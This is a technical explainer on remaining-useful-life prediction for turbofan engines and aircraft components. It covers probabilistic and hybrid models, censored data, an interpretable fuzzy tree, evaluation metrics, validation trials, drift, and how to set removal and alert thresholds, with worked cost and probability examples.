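A network can give two outputs for each engine instead of one: a mean life μ and a variance σ². Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trains one this way on C-MAPSS. Leaving out a constant, and writing y for the true remaining life, the basic penalty for each prediction is:

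(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The first term penalizes errors, but less so when the predicted uncertainty is large. The second penalizes large uncertainty, so the network can't minimize the total penalty by always predicting a large uncertainty. Suppose a prediction is wrong by 20 flights. The penalty is 9.6 if the predicted standard deviation is 5 flights, 4.1 if it is 60, and 3.5, the lowest possible, if it is 20. Over many engines, the penalty is lowest when the predicted uncertainty is close to the network's typical error for similar engines. Sharma also multiplies the penalty by 2.5 for engines with fewer than 30 flights left, where a mistake matters most.

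A 95% range should contain the true life 95% of the time, and Sharma's ranges did so between 93.5% and 95.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is good agreement, but only for simulated engines much like those in the training data. The variance describes scatter in that data, so it can be too small for a new type of fault. Training several networks separately and treating disagreement between them as a warning can partly address this, but the networks may all make the same error because they learned from the same engines.

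### Hybrids

Some hybrids run a physical simulation alongside the real engine. Software adjusts the efficiency of each simulated component until the simulated temperatures and pressures match the measured ones. It then passes those efficiencies to a neural network along with the sensor readings. Cheng and Miao describe a 2022 design that also supplied "virtual sensors", quantities the simulation calculates but no instrument measures. In N-CMAPSS, these include the temperature at the burner outlet.

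The network no longer has to learn how altitude and speed affect every reading, so it should need fewer recorded failures to train on and work better on unfamiliar routes. It still learns from past engines how a loss of efficiency leads to failure, and it extrapolates that relationship no better than before. In other hybrids, the physical model projects the damage, and a network corrects the projection based on the model's errors on past parts. In the crack example, the network might learn that cracks near a certain row of rivets grow 20% faster than the formula predicts.

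A hybrid needs both a working physical model and sensor histories, so it is the most expensive option to build. It also tends to perform better in research than it would in service. On the N-CMAPSS dataset, for example, the simulator that produced the data can also serve as the physical model, so the model matches the data more closely than it would match data from any real engine.

### Training with components that never failed

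Most component histories in a real fleet are censored, meaning they end before a failure. For example, out of ten identical valves, four might fail, at 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 hours, while maintainers remove the other six in working order at 5,000 hours.

Of ten valves, four failed after a combined 14,000 hours, and six were removed at 5,000 hours each without having failed. If an analyst drops the six, the average life appears to be 14,000/4, or 3,500 hours. If the analyst counts the removals as failures, it appears to be 44,000/10, or 4,400 hours. Both figures are far too low, since six of the ten valves had already lasted 5,000 hours.

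The standard solution is to have each record contribute only what it shows. A failure at time t contributes f(t), the probability density of failing at that time, while a removal at time c contributes S(c), the probability of lasting beyond it. The analyst then looks for the model that maximises:

L = (product of f(t) over the failures) × (product of S(c) over the removals)

If the failure rate is constant, the estimated mean life is the total running time divided by the number of failures. That is 44,000/4, or 11,000 hours, about three times the estimate from the failures alone.

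The same idea works for a neural network. If maintainers removed a working valve at 5,000 hours, it had at least 1,000 hours left at 4,000. Training should penalise a prediction of 700 hours at that point, but not one of 3,000. If the network predicts a mean and a variance, training can reward the probability it assigns to a remaining life above 1,000 hours. A Wiener process can use such a record more directly, because the wear readings help to estimate the drift whether or not the valve failed.

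Dropping censored records makes predicted lives too short, so staff get more false alerts and remove sound components. It can also leave the training data with few examples of the gradual wear the predictor is supposed to recognise. If maintainers catch most slow failures in time, the remaining histories come mainly from components that failed too fast to catch.

More dangerously, the formula for L assumes that a removed valve was as likely to fail as one of the same age that stayed in service. If maintainers removed the valves that looked worst, the true life is shorter than 11,000 hours and the predictor will overestimate remaining life. The analyst then has to model failure and removal together, as Lindqvist and Langseth do, or include the condition readings that prompted the removal.

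Every training engine in C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS runs until it fails, so neither dataset has training examples of engines taken out of service before failure. A network that does well on these datasets may need a different training method before it can use an airline's own records.

### An inspectable design

Most deep networks give a remaining life without saying which part of the engine is wearing out. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, built a predictor for N-CMAPSS that an engineer can read rule by rule. Its input is the average of each of 13 sensors during the cruise, and it works in four levels:

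1. Ten small sets of rules each use three sensors to estimate how much efficiency or airflow one module has lost. The modules are the fan, two compressors and two turbines.
2. Fixed thresholds turn these losses into a damage score from 0 to 1 for each module.
3. More rules combine the module scores into one score for each of the engine's two shafts.
4. A last set of rules turns the two shaft scores into a remaining life.

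The rules are "fuzzy" because a reading can belong partly to two categories. If a temperature counts as 70% high and 30% medium, and the matching rules give efficiency losses of 0.002 and 0.001, the combined loss is 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0017. A single rule set covering three categories for all 13 sensors would need about 1.6 million rules, but splitting it into a tree of smaller sets reduces this to 411.

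The tree has 333 adjustable parameters. Henry and colleagues first fit the 270 in the first level to the true losses of efficiency and airflow, which the simulator records. They then freeze that level and set the damage thresholds from the spread of losses across the training engines. They fit only the other 63 parameters, in the top two levels, to remaining life. Otherwise, training could change the "compressor damage" score to whatever number best improved the life estimate, and the score would no longer measure compressor damage.

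Preventing training from reshaping the damage scores makes the predictions less accurate. When Henry and colleagues let training reshape the scores, the average error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 flights, a difference of about 1.3. Comparing the two versions engine by engine gives a larger difference of 2.14 flights, with a 95% range of 1.13 to 3.34. The second figure is the better guide because it removes the effect of which engines happen to be in each test, though it comes from only 11 engines.

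That is the cost of protecting the damage scores, and choosing a small tree over a large network may cost more. Henry and colleagues set their results beside those of earlier N-CMAPSS predictors:

| Predictor | Parameters | Error (flights) | What it shows about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 4,089,465 | 6.24 | Nothing |
| Smaller convolutional network | 1,030,000 | 12.5 | Nothing |
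| Deep Gaussian process | 169,401 | 7.31 | Nothing, but gives a range for the life |
| Compact neural network | 10,631 | 8.20 | Type of failure |
| Fuzzy tree, all faults | 333 | 11.51 | Damage score for each module |
| Fuzzy tree, engines with several faults | 333 | 8.44 | Damage score for each module |

The studies used different engines, inputs and caps, so the errors in the table aren't directly comparable. Capping the tree's target also gives it an advantage over any predictor without a cap. Still, the best network's error across all faults is about five flights lower than the tree's, on engines that last about 75 flights on average. The errors of the 2026 networks tested on C-MAPSS can't be compared directly with these either, because an error of 10 flights is much less serious on engines that last between 128 and 362 flights.

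An engineer who has to decide which module to open may well accept a prediction that is a few flights less accurate in exchange for a damage score. But the scores aren't equally reliable. Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each loss and found clear readings for the high-pressure compressor and for the efficiency of the low-pressure turbine. No combination could isolate damage to the fan or the low-pressure compressor, which becomes a problem when a fan fault occurs that the tree wasn't trained on.

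An airline copying the design would also need a substitute for the simulator's record of each module's true losses. Real engines have no such record, so the airline would have to estimate the losses from a physical model or workshop measurements, and any errors in those estimates would be built into the first level. The tree also gives a single figure for remaining life, with no range around it.

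## Testing the predictor before and during service

A predictor with an average error of 8 flights may still be unfit for service. Most of its errors may be overestimates, or they may be concentrated just before failure, when they do the most harm. Engineers first look for these patterns in records of past failures, where they know how long each part lasted. On working aircraft, they often never learn how long a part would have lasted, because someone removes it before it fails.

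### Average error and the 2008 score

Most studies report root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (predicted life − true life)²)

If four predictions are wrong by 5, 5, 5 and 25 flights, the average error is 10 flights but the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 13.2, because squaring gives the largest error more weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so an engine that fails 25 flights earlier than predicted counts the same as one that would have lasted 25 flights longer. But an unexpected failure can shut an engine down in the air, while an early removal only wastes some of its life.

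A 2008 prognostics competition on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated engine data, used a score that penalises overestimates more heavily. Cheng and Miao, who still report it, trace it to the paper in which Saxena and colleagues described the simulation. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, each prediction adds:

- e^(d/10) − 1 if the estimate is too long
- e^(−d/13) − 1 if the estimate is too short

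A perfect prediction adds nothing to the score. A prediction that is 20 flights late, meaning the engine fails 20 flights before the predicted date, adds e² − 1, or about 6.4. One that is 20 flights early adds e^(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7.

It is easy to confuse whether a scoring formula penalizes overestimates or underestimates more heavily. In *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), the formula penalizes overestimates more, but the accompanying text describes the reverse. An engineer can catch this mistake by running one known overestimate through the scoring code.

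The score grows so fast with the size of the error that a few bad predictions can dominate it. One prediction that is 60 flights late adds 402, as much as 63 predictions that are each 20 flights late. Cheng and Miao trained one convolutional network five times on data from engines with a fan fault, changing only the random starting point. Across the five runs, the RMSE varied little, averaging 9.3 flights with a standard deviation of 0.4, but the score averaged 305,000 with a standard deviation of 377,000.

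The constants 10 and 13 also do not represent anyone's costs. They make a 20-flight overestimate about 1.7 times as bad as a 20-flight underestimate, which is probably far too lenient for a main bearing and may be too harsh for a cabin fan.

### Accuracy near the end of life

Neither measure takes account of how much life is left. An overestimate of 10 flights is a nuisance when the engine has 100 flights left, but with 10 left it doubles the apparent life. Relative accuracy corrects for this:

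relative accuracy = 1 − (size of error / true remaining life)

The same 10-flight error gives 0.9 with 100 flights left and 0 with 10 left.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes this measure and others that follow a component through its life. One checks whether predictions fall within a band around the true remaining life that narrows as failure approaches. With a band of 20%, a prediction may be wrong by 20 flights when 100 are left, but by only two when 10 are left. Another, the prognostic horizon, is how long before failure the predictions come within a fixed margin of error, such as 10 flights, and stay there. If this happens 60 flights before failure, the planner has 60 flights in which to act.

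An accurate prediction can also come too late. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, define a point after which a new prediction is useless because too little time remains for a repair. If an engine change takes 15 flights to arrange, a test should give no credit for predictions made during the engine's last 15 flights, however accurate they are.

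Sharma is one of the few to report errors near failure separately. On the four C-MAPSS sets, the RMSE was 16.2 to 20.0 flights overall and 5.1 to 7.2 flights for engines within 30 flights of failure. The error is smaller near failure, where accuracy matters most, but these engines have about 15 flights left on average, so the typical error is still a third to a half of their remaining life.

### Calibration and interval coverage

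A predictor is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. If it gives each of 200 engines a 10% chance of failing within 50 flights, about 20 should fail in that time. If 40 do, the planner has been taking twice the risk they accepted. Two hundred predictions from successive flights of only five engines would be much weaker evidence, because predictions for the same engine tend to be wrong together.

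Interval coverage is the same test applied to ranges. If a predictor gives a 95% range for each of 40 engines, about two should fail outside their range. With a well-calibrated predictor, six or more would do so only about 1.4% of the time, so six is a good reason to distrust the predictor being tested.

Good coverage can still hide several faults:

- The ranges may be too wide to use. A range of 0 to 400 flights will nearly always contain the true life.
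- The failures outside the range may all fall on the dangerous side. Of 100 engines with 95% ranges, two or three should fail before the range begins. If five do and none outlasts its range, coverage is exactly 95% but early failures are twice as common as they should be.
- The ranges may be worst near failure. If 870 of 900 early predictions and 80 of 100 late ones contain the true life, overall coverage is 95%, but only 80% where staff most need it.

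An engineer should therefore count early failures separately, and repeat the count for components close to the end of their lives.

### Why published scores can't be ranked

Published prediction errors on N-CMAPSS, the newer simulated engine data, range from about 2 flights to more than 12. As the last section showed, differences in engines, inputs and caps make these results hard to rank, and Henry and colleagues say they do not intend to rank them.

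Eight of the 15 earlier studies that Cheng and Miao compare used only one of the data sets, DS02. Some kept every sensor reading, and one kept one in a thousand. Some also gave the network readings from the simulator's virtual sensors.

Cheng and Miao's experiments show how much these choices matter. Their best network had an error of 2.1 flights on one set and 7.3 on another. Changing only the caps on remaining life, from 33–52 flights to 25–38, cut its average error across nine sets from 4.6 flights to 3.0. It beat the convolutional network on cruise data but did very slightly worse when both used data from whole flights. Cheng and Miao also report each network's error at the point in training where it did best on the test engines. An airline can't pick that point for engines that haven't failed yet, so its errors would probably be larger.

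The test sets are small too. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists more than 52,000 training samples for DS02, but they come from six engines, and the test set has only three engines. One unusual engine could change which of two predictors scores better.

Some high scores come from careless splitting of the data. Two windows of 40 flights that start one flight apart share 39 flights. If software assigns windows to training and testing at random, the test data will contain near-copies of the training data. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, found that careless splitting could raise accuracy at identifying fault conditions from 20–60% to 99.9%. They did not measure the effect on remaining-life predictions, but the same overlap would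 inflate those scores too. To prevent it, they split the record into separate blocks before cutting the windows. Keeping each engine's whole history in either training or testing is stricter, because separate blocks from one engine can still end up in both.

A test can also leak information from the future to the predictor. Henry and colleagues correct each engine's readings against the first fifth of its life, which is the first 15 flights for an engine that will last 75. In service, nobody would know in advance how long the engine will last. Henry and colleagues disclose this and suggest using a fixed number of flights instead, but they haven't measured how that would change their results.

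A high score may also mean very little if the test is easy. *HEPA* (2026) reports that, on the simplest C-MAPSS set, a model based only on how common failure is within each period scores 0.957 out of 1 on one widely used measure of event prediction. Remaining-life errors also need to be compared with those of a simple predictor. On the engines with fan faults, two of Cheng and Miao's four networks had errors of 13.9 and 14.0 flights, with remaining life capped at 43 flights. For an engine that lasts 86 flights, always predicting 32 would give an error of 13.9, so those two networks had probably learned almost nothing about the fault.

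The 2008 competition had a good safeguard against most of this. NASA kept the true remaining lives secret and, as Ramasso and Saxena describe, let each entrant submit predictions for the final set only once. An operator can test a vendor the same way by handing over sensor histories from its own fleet, withholding the failure dates and accepting only one set of predictions.

### The unseen fan fault

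Henry and colleagues also tested how their fuzzy tree, the rule-based predictor described earlier, performs when an engine fails in an unfamiliar way. They trained it on eight of the nine N-CMAPSS sets, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each set had been left out once.

On eight of the nine sets, the error was between 10.2 and 13.2 flights, averaging about 11.3, close to the tree's error of 11.5 on new engines with familiar faults. On the set in which only the fan deteriorates, the error rose to 19.6 flights, even though some training engines had fans that wore along with everything else. The average over all nine sets was 12.2, so anyone who saw only the average would have missed the problem.

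The errors were also dangerous because they overstated the remaining life. As the fan wore, the tree's damage score rose only part of the way, so the predicted life stayed near its cap while the engine approached failure. To a planner, such an engine would look much like a healthy one. The predictions still tended to fall over each engine's life, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 is a perfect ordering). They could help staff decide which engine to inspect first, but not when to remove it.

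The cause is that the tree, as noted earlier, can't isolate fan damage using cruise averages. Henry and colleagues' untested explanation is that the engine's controller adjusts the fuel to hold the fan at its set speed. Fan damage then shows up as changes in fuel flow and temperature, which other faults also cause.

Using only cruise data may not be the obstacle. Cheng and Miao's best network did the same, and its error on the fan-fault engines was 4.7 flights. But it had the advantages of detailed readings instead of averages, a lower cap, and training on other engines with the same fault, so it never had to distinguish fan damage from anything else. The comparison suggests that averaging and unfamiliarity with the fault caused much of the larger error, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

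A test of whether the predictor is ready for service should leave each known type of fault out of the training data in turn and report the worst result as well as the average. If the predictor fails on one type, the operator needs another way to catch that fault, such as an inspection or an extra sensor.

### What simulated fleets leave out

Even this test uses engines that are tidier than real ones. Henry and colleagues list three properties of N-CMAPSS that limit what any predictor can prove on it:

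- **No repairs.** Damage only grows. On a real engine, a compressor wash or a new blade can restore some performance. The fuzzy tree smooths its readings over several flights, so it would take about seven flights to register 87% of such a change.
- **No survivors.** The data has no censored records, as noted earlier. In a fleet where everything fails on a similar schedule, age alone is a strong clue, and Henry and colleagues withheld it from the tree for that reason.
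- **No healthy engines.** Every engine has at least one part that will deteriorate. The data can't show how often a predictor would raise a false alert in a fleet where most engines are sound.

Real data is also messier. Baldo (2026), in *An Industrial PHM Framework Aimed at Condition-Based Maintenance and Fleet Management*, used records from a fleet of military jet trainers to predict the health of the actuators that move the tail. The aircraft often didn't record the necessary signals or sampled them too slowly, and records in separate databases didn't agree. A predictor that needs 14 clean sensor channels may not get the data it needs from such a fleet.

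### A trial without action

The safest way to find out how a predictor copes with real aircraft is to record its predictions and not act on them. The required maintenance continues as before, so the trial takes away no existing protection. For a hydraulic pump, it might run as follows:

1. The engineer freezes the software version and writes down what will count as success. For example, the predictor foresees a failure if it puts the pump's remaining life below 60 flight hours at least 20 hours before the pump fails.
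2. The predictor runs on live data from the whole fleet, and the system stores each prediction with its time and inputs. If data arrives late, the prediction counts as late.
3. Planners and maintainers don't see the predictions, which could otherwise change what they inspect and remove.
4. Whenever a pump fails or comes off the aircraft, a maintainer records its condition without knowing what the predictor gave.
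5. The engineer compares predictions with findings for every pump, including those that never gave trouble, since they are the only source of false alerts.

It would be wrong for the operator to ignore a strong warning about a dangerous failure. Someone outside the maintenance team should see the most serious warnings and have the power to order an inspection. An inspection means the trial won't produce a clean result for that component, and any defect found goes through the usual mandatory reporting.

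The main limit is the number of failures. Suppose the trial covers 60 and the predictor foresees them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

If a predictor foresees all of 60 failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. If it misses one of the 60, the upper limit is 7.7%. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would have to foresee about 300 failures without missing any.

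The limit is much looser for each type of failure taken separately. If five of the 60 pumps failed through a burst seal, catching all five is still compatible with missing 45% of burst seals. Pooling the types could hide a weakness in predicting one of them, just as averaging hid the fan fault.

A fleet with 20 such failures a year needs three years to produce 60, and the vendor will probably have changed the software by then. Most operators will therefore have to start using a predictor with less evidence than they would like, which is a good reason to use it first for advice or extra inspections rather than for cancelling required tasks.

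### Drift and model updates

A predictor that passed its trial can become less accurate without any change to its code if a sensor's readings drift or suddenly shift. The pump in the last section wears by 0.004 per cycle on average and has a mean remaining life of 100 cycles. If a maintainer fits a new sensor that reads wear 0.04 too low, the estimate rises to 110 cycles although the pump's condition has not changed.

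Usage can change too. If the airline moves the aircraft to routes that wear the pump at 0.005 per cycle, the pump has only 80 cycles left on average. A predictor that still uses the old rate will keep predicting 100, even if every sensor is working perfectly. New parts suppliers, different fluids and changed repair methods can have the same effect.

Sensor faults are easier to catch than changes in use. Software can compare each reading with the one from the matching sensor on the aircraft's other engine, and with the range in the training data. To catch changes in use, engineers need to track routes, loads and flight lengths, and check whether pumps are wearing at the predicted rate.

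The number of alerts is another useful signal. If a fleet averages six a month, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one month in 700, and none in about one month in 400. A month with no alerts is therefore a reason to check that the data is still arriving.

The usual response to drift is to retrain the predictor on recent data, but evidence for the old predictor doesn't necessarily apply to the retrained one. Even training the same design on the same data can give different results. When Cheng and Miao trained one recurrent network five times on the same engines, its error averaged 4.4 flights, with a standard deviation also of 4.4.

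A lower average error isn't enough to approve an update. If the average error over 100 past engines falls from 8 flights to 7, it may have fallen from 8 to 6 for ninety engines and risen from 8 to 16 for the other ten, which all had the same fault. The engineer should compare the versions engine by engine, on histories that neither version used in training. The new version can then run alongside the old one for a while without anyone acting on its predictions, and the operator should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

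### Evidence lost through early removal

When staff act on predictions, they lose much of the evidence needed to check them. If the predictor estimates that a pump will last another 50 hours and a maintainer replaces it after 20, nobody will know whether it would have lasted 50. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics: ignoring a prediction risks a failure, while acting on it "eliminates all chances of validating the correctness of the prediction itself".

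The remaining records are misleading. Suppose 100 pumps are deteriorating. The predictor leads staff to remove 90 before they fail, and the other ten fail without warning. The predictor's detection rate is 0% if the operator counts only the failures, and 90% if the operator also counts every removal as a success, although some of the removed pumps may have had years left.

Shop teardown recovers part of the evidence. A maintainer takes the removed pump apart and measures the wear, ideally before seeing the prediction. If the predicted wear was 90% of the limit and the measured wear is 50%, the removal was probably premature. Deep scoring confirms that the pump was deteriorating, but doesn't show that it would have failed on the predicted date.

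A teardown that finds no damage doesn't prove that the predictor was wrong. Henry and colleagues cite an estimate that about one reported fault in six ends with no fault found, and some of those faults may be intermittent and not appear on the bench. Workshops should also open some pumps that the predictor rated healthy and that were removed for other reasons. Otherwise they will open only the pumps it flagged and won't find damage it missed in the others.

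Taking a component apart can also change it. Saxena and colleagues warn that repeated disassembly during run-to-failure tests shifts the date of failure. If a pump is taken apart for inspection and returned to service, its failure date is therefore a slightly less reliable test of a prediction made before the inspection.

Operators can check whether a predictor is making one dangerous error, understating the risk of failure, without a teardown. Suppose it gives each of 200 pumps a 2% chance of failing before its planned removal date. About four should fail early. If 12 do, the stated risk is almost certainly too low, because if 2% were correct, 12 or more would fail in less than one in 1,000 such groups. The test can't detect a predictor that is too pessimistic. To check for that, an operator could leave a random selection of flagged components in service a little longer, but only where a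 failure is cheap and harmless, as with many cabin fans.

### When to withdraw a predictor

Before operators start using a predictor, they should decide under what conditions they would stop, because by the time it fails they will have reorganised staff and spares around it. They have few existing criteria to copy. In 2019, *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems* noted that the field still needed research on what scores should count as acceptable.

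For the 200 pumps above, the operator might withdraw the predictor if too many fail before their removal dates in a year. The choice of limit involves a trade-off:

| Withdraw after | Chance of withdrawing a sound predictor (true risk 2%) | Chance of withdrawing a bad one (true risk 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 early failures | 11% | 69% |
| 10 early failures | 0.7% | 28% |

Under the stricter standard of proof, a predictor with twice the stated risk would stay in use for another year in nearly three cases out of four. Where failure is dangerous, the operator should use the less strict standard and accept more unnecessary withdrawals.

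Some events should lead to suspension without any statistics:

- A missed failure endangers the aircraft, and nobody can yet explain why the predictor missed it.
- The aircraft, its parts or its routes change in a way that the tests didn't cover.
- Too much data is missing for the predictor to run as often as it did in the trial.
- A software update goes into service without a comparison against the old version.

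A predictor that raises too many false alerts may deserve withdrawal because of cost or because staff have begun to ignore it, but there is usually time to adjust it first. The operator can also withdraw a predictor from only some tasks. If it misses burst seals but still detects gradual wear, the operator can keep it for wear and bring back an inspection for the seals.

The operator also needs to be able to return to its earlier maintenance methods. If the predictor has replaced a regular inspection, withdrawing it may make that inspection due on every aircraft at once. With 40 aircraft, two hangar bays and a day's work on each aircraft, clearing the backlog takes 20 days. An operator that has kept the tools, trained maintainers and some spare hangar time can withdraw a doubtful predictor promptly. Without them, it will be under pressure to keep using the predictor.

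## Setting removal dates and alert thresholds

Planners need more than a forecast of remaining life to set a removal date. They can remove a component only when they have a hangar slot, a spare and a crew, so they usually have to choose between the slot available now and the next one. The choice depends on how likely the component is to fail before the later slot, and on what would happen if it did.

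### Same mean, different decision

Suppose a predictor gives a pump a mean remaining life of 60 cycles. The planner can replace it today or in 40 cycles' time. If the forecast follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

P(failure before the slot) = Φ((40 − 60) / standard deviation)

The chance of failure is about 9% with a standard deviation of 15 cycles, and about 0.003%, or one in 32,000, with a standard deviation of 5. Mitici, de Pater and colleagues write in *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics* that most research still gives only a single figure, such as "60 cycles", which limits its use in maintenance planning.

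Current predictors can achieve both spreads, but 15 is more realistic for a component with 60 cycles left, because Sharma's prediction errors on simulated engines fell to about 5 flights only near failure.

A planned removal costs $10,000 and a failure costs $200,000. These pumps last about 200 cycles, so each extra cycle of use is worth about $50, and waiting 40 cycles is worth up to $2,000.

| Expected cost | Remove now | Wait (standard deviation 15) | Wait (standard deviation 5) |
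|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | $0 | $18,240 | $10 |
| Planned removal | $10,000 | $9,090 | $10,000 |
| Value of extra use | $0 | −$1,970 | −$2,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$25,360** | **$8,010** |

The two pumps have the same mean forecast, but the planner should replace the one with the more uncertain forecast today and leave the other in place. Waiting saves $2,000, but a failure costs $190,000 more than a planned removal, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 2,000/190,000, or about 1%. For these pumps, that requires a forecast with a standard deviation below about 8.7 cycles.

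### Choosing the threshold

A common rule sets the threshold at the cost of a planned removal divided by the cost of a failure, which is 1/20, or 5%. This is too high because the rule counts the $10,000 cost of removal as saved by waiting, when the operator will nearly always have to spend it at the next slot anyway. If the standard deviation is 10, the chance of failure is 2.3%, so an operator following the rule would wait, although waiting costs about $12,300 and removal costs $10,000.

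In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) tested the rule on 2,000 simulated components. The best threshold was below the simple ratio at every ratio they tried.

*Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2026) derives a rule that avoids the mistake. The rule compares the extra cost of a possible failure with the value of the cycles gained, and values each cycle at the fleet's long-run maintenance cost per cycle. The 1% threshold above follows the same logic. In their simulations, the rule did almost as well as a threshold tuned on a million component histories.

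Few operators have a million histories. When Koutas and Straub tuned a threshold on only ten histories, the result could be much worse than the untuned 5%-style rule. With so few failures, a wide range of thresholds leads to the same removals, so an operator can't tell from the data which is best. An operator with few failures should probably calculate its threshold from costs.

The time between maintenance slots matters as much as the threshold. If the planner could replace the pump with the uncertain forecast in 10 cycles instead of 40, the chance of failure before then would be 0.04%. Waiting would add about $80 in expected failure costs and gain $500 of use. If a new forecast ten cycles later gave a mean of 50 cycles and a standard deviation still at 15, waiting another 10 cycles would add about $730 in expected failure costs. That exceeds the $500 gain, so it would be time to remove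 the pump. If the standard deviation had fallen to 10, the pump could stay.

The planner decides separately when to order the spare. Suppose each pump runs until it fails, storing a spare costs $100 a cycle, and a grounded aircraft costs $9,900 a cycle. The spare should then arrive by the time the chance of failure reaches 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%. That happens in 25 cycles for the pump with the more uncertain prediction and in 48 for the other. If delivery takes 20 cycles, the planner has 5 cycles to order the first spare and 28 to order the second. Ordering mistakes can be expensive. Koutas and Straub found much larger differences between ordering rules than between replacement rules.

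### Probability limits for dangerous failures

Expected cost may be enough to set removal dates and alert thresholds when a failure would only delay a flight, because the operator pays for the delay, and its losses and savings average out over hundreds of decisions. It isn't enough when a failure could kill someone, because the people at risk don't share in the savings, and money saved on removals can't make up for an accident.

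A cost rule also allows some failures by design. In simulations by Kamariotis and colleagues, some components failed under the simple rule even when failure cost far more than replacement.

Putting a very high price on an accident doesn't solve the problem, because the allowed risk still rises with the value of waiting. Suppose a failure costs $20 million and waiting is still worth $2,000. The cost rule then allows a 0.01% chance of failure. In a busy holiday week, when the airline has sold more tickets, removing the pump might also mean cancelling flights worth $100,000. The rule would then allow a chance of about 0.5%, roughly 50 times as high.

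A probability limit doesn't change with the season. The operator fixes the highest chance of failure it will accept, and the planner must remove the component before the forecast reaches it. For the two pumps, some illustrative limits give these dates:

| Highest accepted chance of failure | Latest removal (standard deviation 15) | Latest removal (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 cycles | 51 cycles |
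| 0.1% | 13 cycles | 44 cycles |
| One in a million | Already overdue | 36 cycles |

The cost calculation favoured leaving the second pump in place until the slot at 40 cycles. A limit of one in a million rules that out, so the planner would have to find an earlier slot. The planner can still use costs to choose among the dates the limit allows.

The last row also relies on the far tail of the bell curve, which can't be checked with only a few dozen failures. Suppose the predictor misses the fault in one pump out of 200, and half of the pumps with missed faults fail before the slot. Missed faults alone then give a 0.25% chance of failure, about 80 times the stated 0.003%.

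### Why most alerts can be wrong

Many systems raise an alert when a score crosses a threshold, without giving a full forecast. Suppose one in 1,000 components will fail soon. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 components:

- 100 will fail soon, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are sound, and it flags 1,998 of them.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts (4.5%) are correct. The detector is good, but sound components so outnumber faulty ones that even a small error rate produces about 21 false alerts for every correct one.

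Raising the threshold removes false alerts at the price of missed failures. The table assumes that scores for sound and failing components follow bell curves of equal width:

| Sound components flagged | False alerts | Failures caught | Failures missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8,500 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 79 | 21 | 28% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 56 | 44 | 74% |

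The best setting depends on the cost of checking an alert. If a check costs $2,000 and a missed failure costs $200,000, false alerts and missed failures together cost about $5.0 million at the 2% setting and $4.6 million at the 0.2% setting. If a check costs $500, the totals are $2.0 million and $4.3 million, so the 2% setting, which has the lower alert threshold, is much better.

This is a good reason to follow an alert with a cheap check, such as an oil sample, before removing anything. Suppose the check confirms 90% of the failing components and clears 95% of the sound ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. Maintainers then remove about 86 failing components and 100 sound ones, so 46% of removals are justified. But the check also clears nine or ten failing components that the detector had flagged, which raises missed failures from 5 to about 14.

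Operators can also limit the detector to groups of components in which failures are more common. If one in 50 components of a certain age or from a certain supplier will fail soon, 49% of the same detector's alerts for that group will be correct.

A buyer should ask what period a quoted false-alert rate covers. If a 2% rate applies to each flight and the errors are independent, 64% of sound components will trigger at least one false alert within 50 flights. Real errors tend to recur on the same components, so the share would probably be lower, but still well above 2%.

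### False alerts and needless work in service

There is much less published evidence from working fleets than from simulations. The earlier estimate that about one reported fault in six ends with no fault found is a rough guide at best. Henry and colleagues take it from a 2018 paper on aircraft hydraulic equipment, so it doesn't measure how often remaining-life predictors are wrong. A system that predicts rare failures weeks ahead could easily do worse, as the 4.5% example shows.

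The problem persists in newer software. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Repeated false alerts waste money and can lead staff to ignore correct ones.

An engine removed because of a false alert also takes up workshop space, and when shops are full, this can delay the repair of another engine that really is wearing out. Henry and colleagues cite an industry estimate that limited shop capacity would add $5.7 billion to airlines' engine costs in 2025.

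Maintenance can also damage a sound machine. On 21 September 2014, a Delta Boeing 747 was about 400 feet up after taking off from Atlanta when a compressor blade failed and one engine lost power and caught fire. Aerossurance's *'Aggressive' Grit Blasting Maintenance Leads to Engine Fire & IFSD* (2016), which draws on the US accident investigators' report, traces the failure to the way a repair shop had cleaned engine parts by blasting them with grit. A needless removal exposes a sound engine to the same kind of mistake, although the shop in this case wasn't responding to a false alert.

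If every alert leads to a repair, and a botched repair is as bad as the failure it was meant to prevent, acting on alerts does more harm than good when the chance of botching a repair is higher than the share of alerts that are right.

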